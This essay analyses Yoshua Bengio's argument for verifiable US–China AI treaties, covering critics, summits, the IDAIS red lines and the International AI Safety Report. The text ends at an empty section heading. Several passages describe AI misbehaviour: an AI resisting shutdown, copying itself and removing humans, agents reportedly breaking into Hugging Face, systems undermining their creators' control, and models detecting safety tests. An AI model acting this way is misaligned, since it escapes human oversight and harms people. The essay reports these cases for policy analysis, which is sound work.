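# Yoshua Bengio's case for verifiable AI agreements between the United States and China

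## What Bengio proposes and the two conditions he sets

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, argues that the United States and China can and should make binding agreements on advanced AI despite their rivalry and mutual distrust. He teaches at the Université de Montréal, founded the Mila research institute, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. In spring 2023 he began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI and signed an open letter asking developers to slow work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but the unexpected speed of progress had changed his mind.

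Bengio sets two conditions for an agreement. The United States and China must share an interest in it, and each must be able to check that the other is keeping it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly surpasses the best humans at nearly all of them. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Verification is any process one party to an agreement uses to check that another is keeping it.

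### From a treaty to a treaty that rivals can check

Bengio has called for treaties since he first took a public stand on AI risk. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he cited the regulation of nuclear weapons after the Second World War as a precedent. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he demanded agreements "with real teeth". Ideally, he wrote, the most powerful systems would be held by neutral international organisations, a cross between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly. Governments could monitor and punish states that started AI projects in secret.

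Bengio presented a fuller version to the US Senate on July 25, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he asked for rules "beyond voluntary guidelines": minimum global standards enforced by each country's own regulators, trade barriers to pressure reluctant countries to comply, a worldwide treaty, and a UN agency modeled on the IAEA. He also said he had once expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now expected it in a few years to a couple of decades. The shorter timelines worried him most because regulators and international bodies would probably need more than five years to prepare.

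Nine days later, Bengio told the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, that talks with China were the "immediate and primary action". The *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) called for the two countries to agree on principles for managing and monitoring AI risks, a procedure for revising those principles as research advanced, and a commitment not to use powerful AI to attack each other or to destabilise each other's government and economy. The G7, the UN and countries without advanced AI would join later, and the poorer countries would receive a share of the benefits in return.

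The same statement contains a second proposal that fits poorly with the first. Bengio also wanted a coalition of democracies, perhaps the Five Eyes intelligence partners, to fund a network of non-profit laboratories doing classified research on defences against rogue AI. He meant this as insurance in case someone built such a system despite any treaties, but a reader in Beijing could easily think the laboratories had another purpose.

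These 2023 texts discuss compliance in terms of audits, monitoring and a suitable agency. A year later, Bengio treated it as the problem most likely to make a treaty fail. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he named the two conditions in response to the objection that treaties will not work: a common interest and "compliance verifiability". He went further that October in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper for the Aspen Institute. He wrote that no reliable way of verifying an AI treaty existed, and that work on verification had to come first because without it a treaty would fail to stop an arms race or might never be signed.

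By 2026 Bengio's tone had changed again, mostly because of events. Early in the year he told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past twelve months. He expected informal coordination before formal treaties, and thought an agreement was in countries' "rational interest". In September he spoke to the news agency AFP, not long after OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the interview, published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called AI an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons". He said the world must govern it through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, which society needs time to set up. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" the day before.

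A week later he addressed members of the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for frontier AI, a shared system for reporting incidents, and technical solutions that make AI safe by design, with international agreements to guarantee them. He asked developers to prove to independent experts that their systems are safe, but did not mention how one state would check another. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed verification systems for states at that meeting. Bengio's latest full statement therefore omits his second condition, which he had called indispensable two years before, though one short speech is weak evidence that he has dropped it.

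Much of Bengio's proposal has changed little since 2023. He still wants a binding agreement, still compares AI with nuclear weapons, and still wants the major AI powers to agree first and the wider world to follow, as he said in a July 2026 interview with GZERO Media (2026). Besides the new emphasis on verification, the main change is that he has become more hopeful about engineering safe AI. 80,000 Hours titled its interview with him *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). This matters for a treaty because, without a safe design to require, governments can only agree to stop development.

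### The argument, premise by premise

Bengio has made the argument in pieces, over three years and for different audiences. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls, or that one company or government monopolises, would harm every country.
2. No country can prevent this alone.
3. Rivals can make a treaty work if (a) they have a common interest in it and (b) they can verify each other's compliance.
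4. Both conditions are achievable for AI.
5. Treaties and verification tools take years, so governments should start now.

The claim of universal harm covers two dangers. One is loss of control, which, as Bengio described it in the Aspen paper, requires no malice from anyone. An AI with almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It could copy itself across the internet, influence people through persuasion or cyberattacks, and get rid of people once robots made human labour unnecessary to it. Bengio does not say that this will happen. He cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning authors in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. He argues that stakes this high justify precaution even at much lower odds.

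The other danger is monopoly. Whoever controls the first superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop everyone else from building one. A government that thinks it will come first has less reason to fear this, because it may expect to gain from the monopoly. The United States and China therefore share an interest in preventing monopoly only as long as neither is confident of winning, while they share an interest in preventing loss of control whichever of them expects to win.

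For the claim that no country can manage alone, the clearest support is a small calculation in the 2023 FAQ. Bengio asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, all assuming no change in regulation: that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI (A); that someone on Earth would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal (B); that someone would by mistake make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C); and that existing defences would protect us anyway (D). The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

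P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With illustrative numbers of 50% for A, 10% for B, 20% for C and 50% for D, the result is 7%. B and C refer to "someone on Earth", so a country that supervises its own laboratories perfectly lowers them only by the share of the danger that comes from within its borders.

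In his 2024 essay, Bengio called common interest and verifiability two of the conditions for a treaty's success, which leaves room for others. Elsewhere in the essay, he doubted that a superintelligence would bargain with us in good faith, and observed that deals between people or countries work only when neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty. He did not apply this further condition to the United States and China, but it plainly applies to them. If one of them gained a decisive lead, it could stop bargaining, however good verification was. The time for a treaty would therefore be before anyone has superintelligence.

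The weakest part of Bengio's argument is the premise that AI can meet both conditions, and he is fairly open about this. Governments will have a common interest in practice only if they understand the risk, and he worried that the familiar fear of an adversary's supremacy would outweigh a danger that still looked speculative. Compliance is also hard to check because AI is mostly software, which is easy to modify and hide. Bengio hopes hardware can help, since few companies make the most advanced chips, and designers might build chips that run only code approved by a mutually chosen authority. He acknowledged that this could fail if training became far cheaper or if someone stole a model's weights, since running a copied model does not require the latest chips. The premise therefore depends on research that was unfinished when he made the argument.

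By Bengio's own estimates, a treaty could easily arrive too late even if work on it starts now. He wrote in the 2024 essay that treaties and regulators take "many years, if not decades", and in the Aspen paper that AGI might be a few years or a decade away. His answer is to use several layers of protection, so that no single tool has to suffice, and he counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a win.

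### What the proposal is not

Bengio proposes a treaty under which the United States and China each hold back on the condition that the other does too, rather than asking the United States to slow down alone. He does not oppose caution at home. He signed the 2023 letter, and he told the Security Council that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to, though he added that nobody should count on them to do it. But he takes the fear of China seriously. He believes that democracies protect human rights better than autocracies do, and in the 2024 essay he called the competition between them a "tragic dilemma" because China may leap ahead if the West slows down, but everyone may lose control if nobody does.

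Bengio also does not want either side to rely on the other's word. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that this confidence does not require trust. Not all of Bengio's early proposals met this standard. He suggested to NAIAC that the two countries promise not to use AI to destabilise each other, but such a promise would be hard to verify because cyberattacks and influence campaigns are deniable.

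Bengio disagrees most sharply with those who would rather win the race and set the terms afterwards. In the Aspen paper, he replied that speed addresses one threat, an adversary armed with AGI, but worsens the others. A laboratory in a hurry takes more risks with control, and a government that keeps control of a superintelligence has power that its own citizens may be unable to check. This argument is more persuasive to people who think such a system would be hard to control. Someone who thinks it would be easy will focus on the benefits of winning, and might cite Bengio's recent optimism in support. Bengio would answer that his optimism concerns a method that is promising but not yet working, and that he will not accept even a 1% chance of disaster.

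### What he leaves open

The largest gap in Bengio's proposal is what a treaty would prohibit. His statements imply three quite different treaties. He told the Security Council that no company or country should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". He gave no threshold, and since he had opened the speech with AI agents that launched coordinated cyberattacks, a strict reader might apply the rule to systems that companies already run. In a Bloomberg interview that CEOInterviews excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*, he asked only that American and Chinese companies test for dangerous uses, cyberattacks now and bioweapons later, and not deploy AI that would allow them. In slides from a talk he gave around 2024, he proposed an agreement on risk thresholds and early warning signs, with response plans for when an AI crosses them.

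The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a draft agreement that is more specific than anything Bengio has proposed on limits or the use of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in a training run, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I bans signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence. Article XII acknowledges a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop it, if other methods fail. The trade barriers Bengio suggested to the Senate might get a small country to comply, but they seem unlikely to compel either of the two largest economies.

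Some of this vagueness is sensible. Two governments can begin to talk without agreeing on a number, and Bengio told NAIAC from the start that they would have to revise their standards as the science advanced. But the vagueness makes his second condition harder to meet, because governments can't design a check for a rule they haven't written. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training would look for large clusters of chips, but to enforce a ban on deploying dangerous models they would have to test the models, which means asking a rival for access to some of its most valuable secrets.

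## Would China and the United States both want an agreement?

Many critics of Bengio's proposal say China would never cooperate. He addressed this objection in his July 2024 essay and has added to his answer in interviews since.

Bengio begins with the danger of a rogue superintelligence, which he wrote "would not respect any border". Each government therefore has reason to fear mistakes in the other's laboratories as well as in its own. If people lose control of AI, it will not matter which political system they preferred. This is the strongest part of his answer because it doesn't depend on goodwill, although both governments would have to believe that loss of control could happen.

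Bengio reminds Western readers that the Chinese fear American AI too, and he thinks this fear is one reason their government pushes AI research forward. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become unless they adopt shared guardrails, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Mutual fear gives both countries a reason to race as well as a reason to want limits on each other.

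Bengio thinks the country that is behind has an extra reason to negotiate. He told Bloomberg, in an interview excerpted by CEOInterviews, that the Chinese feel the need for talks even more than the Americans because the leading models are American. This is a plausible reason for China to want talks, but a weaker reason for it to accept limits. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, published an analysis arguing that because China is behind, it gains most by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. A government with that aim would willingly negotiate but avoid signing anything binding.

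Finally, the two countries could work together on safety research, especially research that does not make AI more capable. American scientists set a precedent during the Cold War when they told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so rivals may be able to safely share only a fairly small part of safety research. Methods for testing models are probably the easiest place to start.

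By July 2026 Bengio was also stressing a more modest common interest. He told GZERO Media that both countries want to stop third parties from using AI as a weapon, and that they should reach an agreement as they had on nuclear weapons. This is an easier case to make, but it supports a smaller treaty, because the two governments can keep their models away from terrorists without slowing AI development.

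In the 2024 essay, Bengio conceded to his critics that autocratic governments already use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and that AGI could help them stay in power or even bring about an autocratic world government. He also accepted that AI might provide first-strike weapons, which is why many people in the West refuse to slow down. He worries that leaders will fear a rival more than losing control of AI if AGI is close and nobody has found a safe way to build it.

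### How far shared fear goes

A small game, which is not Bengio's and uses invented numbers, roughly illustrates what shared fear can do on its own.

Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both countries with −20 instead. The expected payoffs to one country are:

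| Probability of disaster | Its choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Restrain | 3 | −0.4 |
| 2% | Race | 4.5 | 0.58 |
| 10% | Restrain | 3 | −2 |
| 10% | Race | 2.5 | −1.1 |

When the chance of disaster, p, is 2%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.58 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Racing against a country that restrains is worth 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p, which falls below 3 once p passes 8%. Above that point, each country does best to restrain as long as the other does. But if the other country races, racing back is still better by 1 − p, because the disaster is just as likely either way and a country that restrains gets nothing if the disaster doesn't happen.

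So when p is above 8%, the game can settle into either mutual restraint or a race, depending on what each country expects the other to do. At p = 10%, a country should hold back only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will too. At p = 20%, 21% confidence is enough. Each side needs less assurance when it is more afraid, but it still needs some. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the race the "suicide region", in which both governments understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

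The results depend heavily on the numbers assumed. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm from AI. Governments that used 5% for p would still race in this game. But if the disaster counts as −100, the threshold drops to about 2%, and someone thinking of human extinction may count it as an even larger loss. On the other hand, being left behind could be much worse than 0. If it counts as −10, the confidence needed at p = 10% rises from 64% to 95%.

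The game also rests on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful because laboratories in a close race have less time for safety. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% when one country races. If the risk rises above about 14% when both race, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races.

### Two arguments for getting further ahead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks no assurance would be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to worry about safety would also see that being months behind could mean being behind forever. It would be tempted to break the agreement and race to build superintelligence, and it would expect its rival to be tempted too.

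Aschenbrenner gives the best version of this argument in a footnote on arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a cheater who built a few more gained little. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because even a small secret programme could then threaten everyone else. He thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and use some of that time to work on safety. Once China knew it had lost, they would offer it noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

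The temptation to break an agreement depends on how decisive a short lead would be. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines and sabotaging missiles with tiny drones. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the counterargument that an early superintelligence might fail to disable a whole arsenal before its owner noticed, and that dozens of warheads could survive. If so, coming second would be bad but survivable, and a government would have less reason to break an agreement out of fear.

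Aschenbrenner's alternative also has a commitment problem. He would wait to bargain until the United States was sure of winning, which is when Bengio expects deals to stop working. China would then have no way to hold the Americans to their promise of noninterference. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have good reason to attack the American programme before it succeeded, and Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this part of the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence is decisive, China would rationally treat an American project to build it as a threat to its existence.

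His footnote also suggests that a treaty would work better if its limits stopped both countries well short of superintelligence. A country that cheated would then still have a long way to go, so the other would have time to respond if it detected the cheating.

Chris McGuire objects that the Chinese government will not accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. He made this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and estimated that China was eight months behind. He grants that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, but thinks the Chinese government worries more about the gap. He adds that Chinese military strategists see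 arms control as a tool that great powers use to protect their advantages. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came nine months before the first substantive US–Soviet nuclear agreements.

McGuire recommends "maximum pressure" alongside a narrow dialogue on safety. The United States would close the loopholes in its controls on chip exports and extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to keep a deal that put even modest limits on it.

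It isn't clear that pressure would have this effect. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators say more curbs will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council, has argued that the controls have already failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, according to The Wire China. McGuire's figures are evidence against the claim that the controls have failed, since he expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. The larger problem is that an American government with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on itself, and McGuire gives no reason to think that it would accept them.

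### What the two governments have agreed so far

China and the United States have officially made a few general commitments on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm (*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*). They held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

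Both of these accounts are American, and the talks had some success. Later in 2024 the two countries agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with that agreement. McGuire calls the agreement sensible but probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

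Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue between governments, but it didn't describe the scope, so each government could describe the dialogue as it liked. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would develop best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, spoke instead of AI's contribution to human civilisation.

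Chinese policy experts were more specific. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and suggested exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to report incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. These experts do not speak for the government, though AI Safety in China notes that they help shape the domestic debate. Their concern about loss of control supports Bengio's case. But, as McGuire would predict, the measures they proposed would not cap China's capabilities. Cai also said that China would reject risk assessments that the United States defined alone, and warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Her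 warning could complicate even a deal on terrorists' use of AI, because terrorists can download openly released models.

The September summit in Washington produced the clearest written result. According to Xinhua's summary of the Chinese release, published in Global Times as *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the two leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also announced the channel. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, a danger Xiao had raised in May, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

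The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish guardrails for AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but the only agreement it describes is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

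A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include this either. If the understanding holds, it goes further than McGuire thought possible. But "involved" could mean that humans choose every target or that they approve a plan once, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

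McGuire's doubts about China also apply to the United States. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. His government had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. In the game, a president who puts the chance of disaster at 2% races regardless of what China does or how well an agreement can be verified.

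The American side has moved somewhat towards cooperation. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to the shared safety research that Bengio suggested. He also said that new risks would require them to cooperate in new areas as AI advanced. Unofficial talks have lasted through worse periods. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its US–China dialogue on AI and national security to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". But so far, both governments clearly acknowledge an interest only in avoiding accidents and keeping dangerous models from third parties. Neither has publicly offered to hold back its own most advanced AI if the other does the same, which is the bargain Bengio wants.

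### Without a deal, and beyond the two powers

Much of what Bengio recommends would be worth doing even without an agreement. He argued in 2024 that there is enough money for both safety and capabilities research if the work starts early. A method for building safe AI would also ease his worry about timing, because leaders would face a less stark choice between safety and keeping up with a rival.

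Bengio also wants AI laboratories to move quickly to very strong cyber and physical security, so that nobody can steal a model's weights. Aschenbrenner wants the same thing to protect the American lead, and thinks China could easily infiltrate the laboratories as they were in 2024. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a race can therefore both back better security. It would make a limit on training more effective and keep models away from terrorists in the meantime.

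Bengio's more ambitious fallback is a network of laboratories under multilateral governance, an idea he developed from the non-profit laboratories he described to NAIAC in 2023. Oversight by several governments would make it harder for any one of them to monopolise AGI. He also suggested that governments require private companies to give board seats to civil society, independent scientists and the international community.

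Countries other than the United States and China could start such a project. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends CERN as a model for middle powers, with pooled funding, shared infrastructure and common oversight. Cost is an obstacle, since Bengio expects the rising price of computation to leave very few organisations able to train the most advanced systems. A network of democracies would also not end the race with China.

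A treaty between the two powers would not be enough in the long run. In 2023, Bengio proposed offering poorer countries a share of AI's benefits. To bring in the Global South, his 2024 essay adds a promise that nobody will use AI to dominate them, economically or otherwise. Cai also insists that AI governance include the Global South. China has already begun to court these countries, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

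The terms would be hard to accept for an American president who wants to preserve his country's lead. Poorer countries would also be asked to accept limits now in return for benefits that may arrive years later, from governments that will by then be much more powerful than they are. In his essay, Bengio doesn't propose a way for those countries to enforce the promise.

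## Building a shared account of the risks: the scientists' dialogues and the Safety Report

Bengio thinks governments will see a common interest in limiting AI only if they understand the risks, and he has spent much of his time since 2023 trying to explain them. He signs joint statements with Chinese and Western scientists about what governments should do. He also chairs groups of experts who review the evidence for governments without recommending policies.

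### Five meetings with Chinese scientists

The joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio founded the series in October 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the founders wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments.

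They first met near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The *IDAIS-Oxford Statement* (2023) asked governments to register all models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Outside auditors would check each developer's security and safety. The scientists also wanted red lines, though they didn't yet define them. Any AI system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies.

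They did so in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and the signatories meant to add more later:

- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It must not take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- It must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
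- It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The ban on deception helps regulators enforce the other bans, because they can learn little from testing a model that hides what it can do. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave the hardest decisions for later, and the ban on self-improvement has already become difficult to apply. Bengio told reporters in July 2026 that AI systems were writing the vast majority of the code for their successors. Whether this violates the ban depends on how much human approval and assistance is enough.

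To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross them. A country would have full access to global markets only if international auditors found that its regulations met a common standard. The scientists also repeated the request from their Oxford meeting that AI developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

At the Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists dealt with enforcement in more detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that national safety authorities agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to a disaster. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system was safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring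 would continue after release.

The signatories also asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, so that states could eventually check each other's claims as well as developers'. Bengio's Chinese co-signatories thus endorsed verification between states, though only as a subject for research, a month before he prioritized it in his Aspen paper.

Announcements of the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai name Hinton and Yao among the prominent attendees, but not Bengio. He did sign the meeting's statement, and is listed third among the signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The signatories warned that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for mandatory safety testing, red lines that an international body could help verify,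 and research into systems that are safe by design.

The London meeting in April 2026 focused more narrowly on the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their statement, the scientists predicted that within a year even non-state actors with minimal capacity would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They asked governments and developers to test models before release and delay the most dangerous ones, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, to make biological attacks harder. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate these measures. All four founders signed the statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

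The London statement lists loss of control only as one of the later risks the world should prepare for. The scientists had shifted their focus towards threats from third parties, which the two governments were most willing to discuss. This shift may make their advice more useful to officials, but it gives less support to the treaty Bengio wants.

One London proposal would directly affect Chinese companies, because many of China's best models are open-weight. The scientists thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. Yao and Zhang accepted the proposal despite concerns like Cai's.

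### What the signatures are worth

The Chinese presence at the meetings grew quickly. According to IDAIS's lists, four of the 19 people who signed the Oxford statement were based in China, compared with 13 of the 24 who signed in Beijing. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. The Chinese signatories therefore include people who build advanced AI and people who advise the state, as well as professors.

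The participants are still a self-selected group. People who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to attend a meeting on how to prevent them, and even less to sign its conclusions. Staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, also sign the statements. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on AI safety. Inviting Bengio's fellow laureate Yann LeCun, who has called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S.", would have reduced that agreement.

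The statements therefore show that prominent Chinese experts share Bengio's diagnosis, but not how common their view is in China or the West. Signing also requires very little of a company. Zhang Peng could endorse a ban on self-improving AI in 2024 without changing anything Zhipu was doing, since no government was about to enforce one.

### The report that governments commissioned

The International AI Safety Report has a broader group of contributors than the scientists' dialogues and a different purpose. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China agreed to support a scientific review of the most advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the experts would summarise existing research rather than produce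 their own, and would make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

Each participating government and international organisation nominates a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write the report have full control over its content. Governments can therefore support the project without endorsing every finding, but they cannot veto any of them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The experts broadly agreed that AI at the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control. They disagreed widely about whether this could happen within the next several years. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood was modest but the harm severe enough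 to deserve attention. They acknowledged that they "continue to disagree" on questions minor and major.

This disagreement weakens Bengio's case for a common interest. A government could cite the experts who found the risk implausible if it wanted to race, or the others if it wanted a treaty.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. By then the evidence on misuse was much firmer. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. Aryamehr Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, highlights the report's findings that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse and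 that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions.

The 2026 Safety Report still concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. Models had also become better at telling a safety test from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. The experts reached their conclusion about loss of control months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and they might now describe the risk differently.

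The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The experts left governments to resolve this dilemma, which also applies to Bengio's call to start on a treaty now.

According to Bengio's announcement of the 2026 edition, 29 nations nominated advisers for it. China, Britain and the European Union backed the report, but the United States did not, although the previous edition had carried the name of the US Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to sign. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were pulling back from international commitments. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier. American experts can still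 use the report, but the government of the country with the leading AI companies no longer supports the effort to give rivals a common account of the risks.

Bengio's two roles are also harder to separate than the terms set at Bletchley suggest. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements with his position as chair of the Safety Report listed under his name. An official who distrusts his politics could use this as a reason to distrust the report, although it doesn't make the findings less accurate and many other experts support them.

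### The UN's scientific panel

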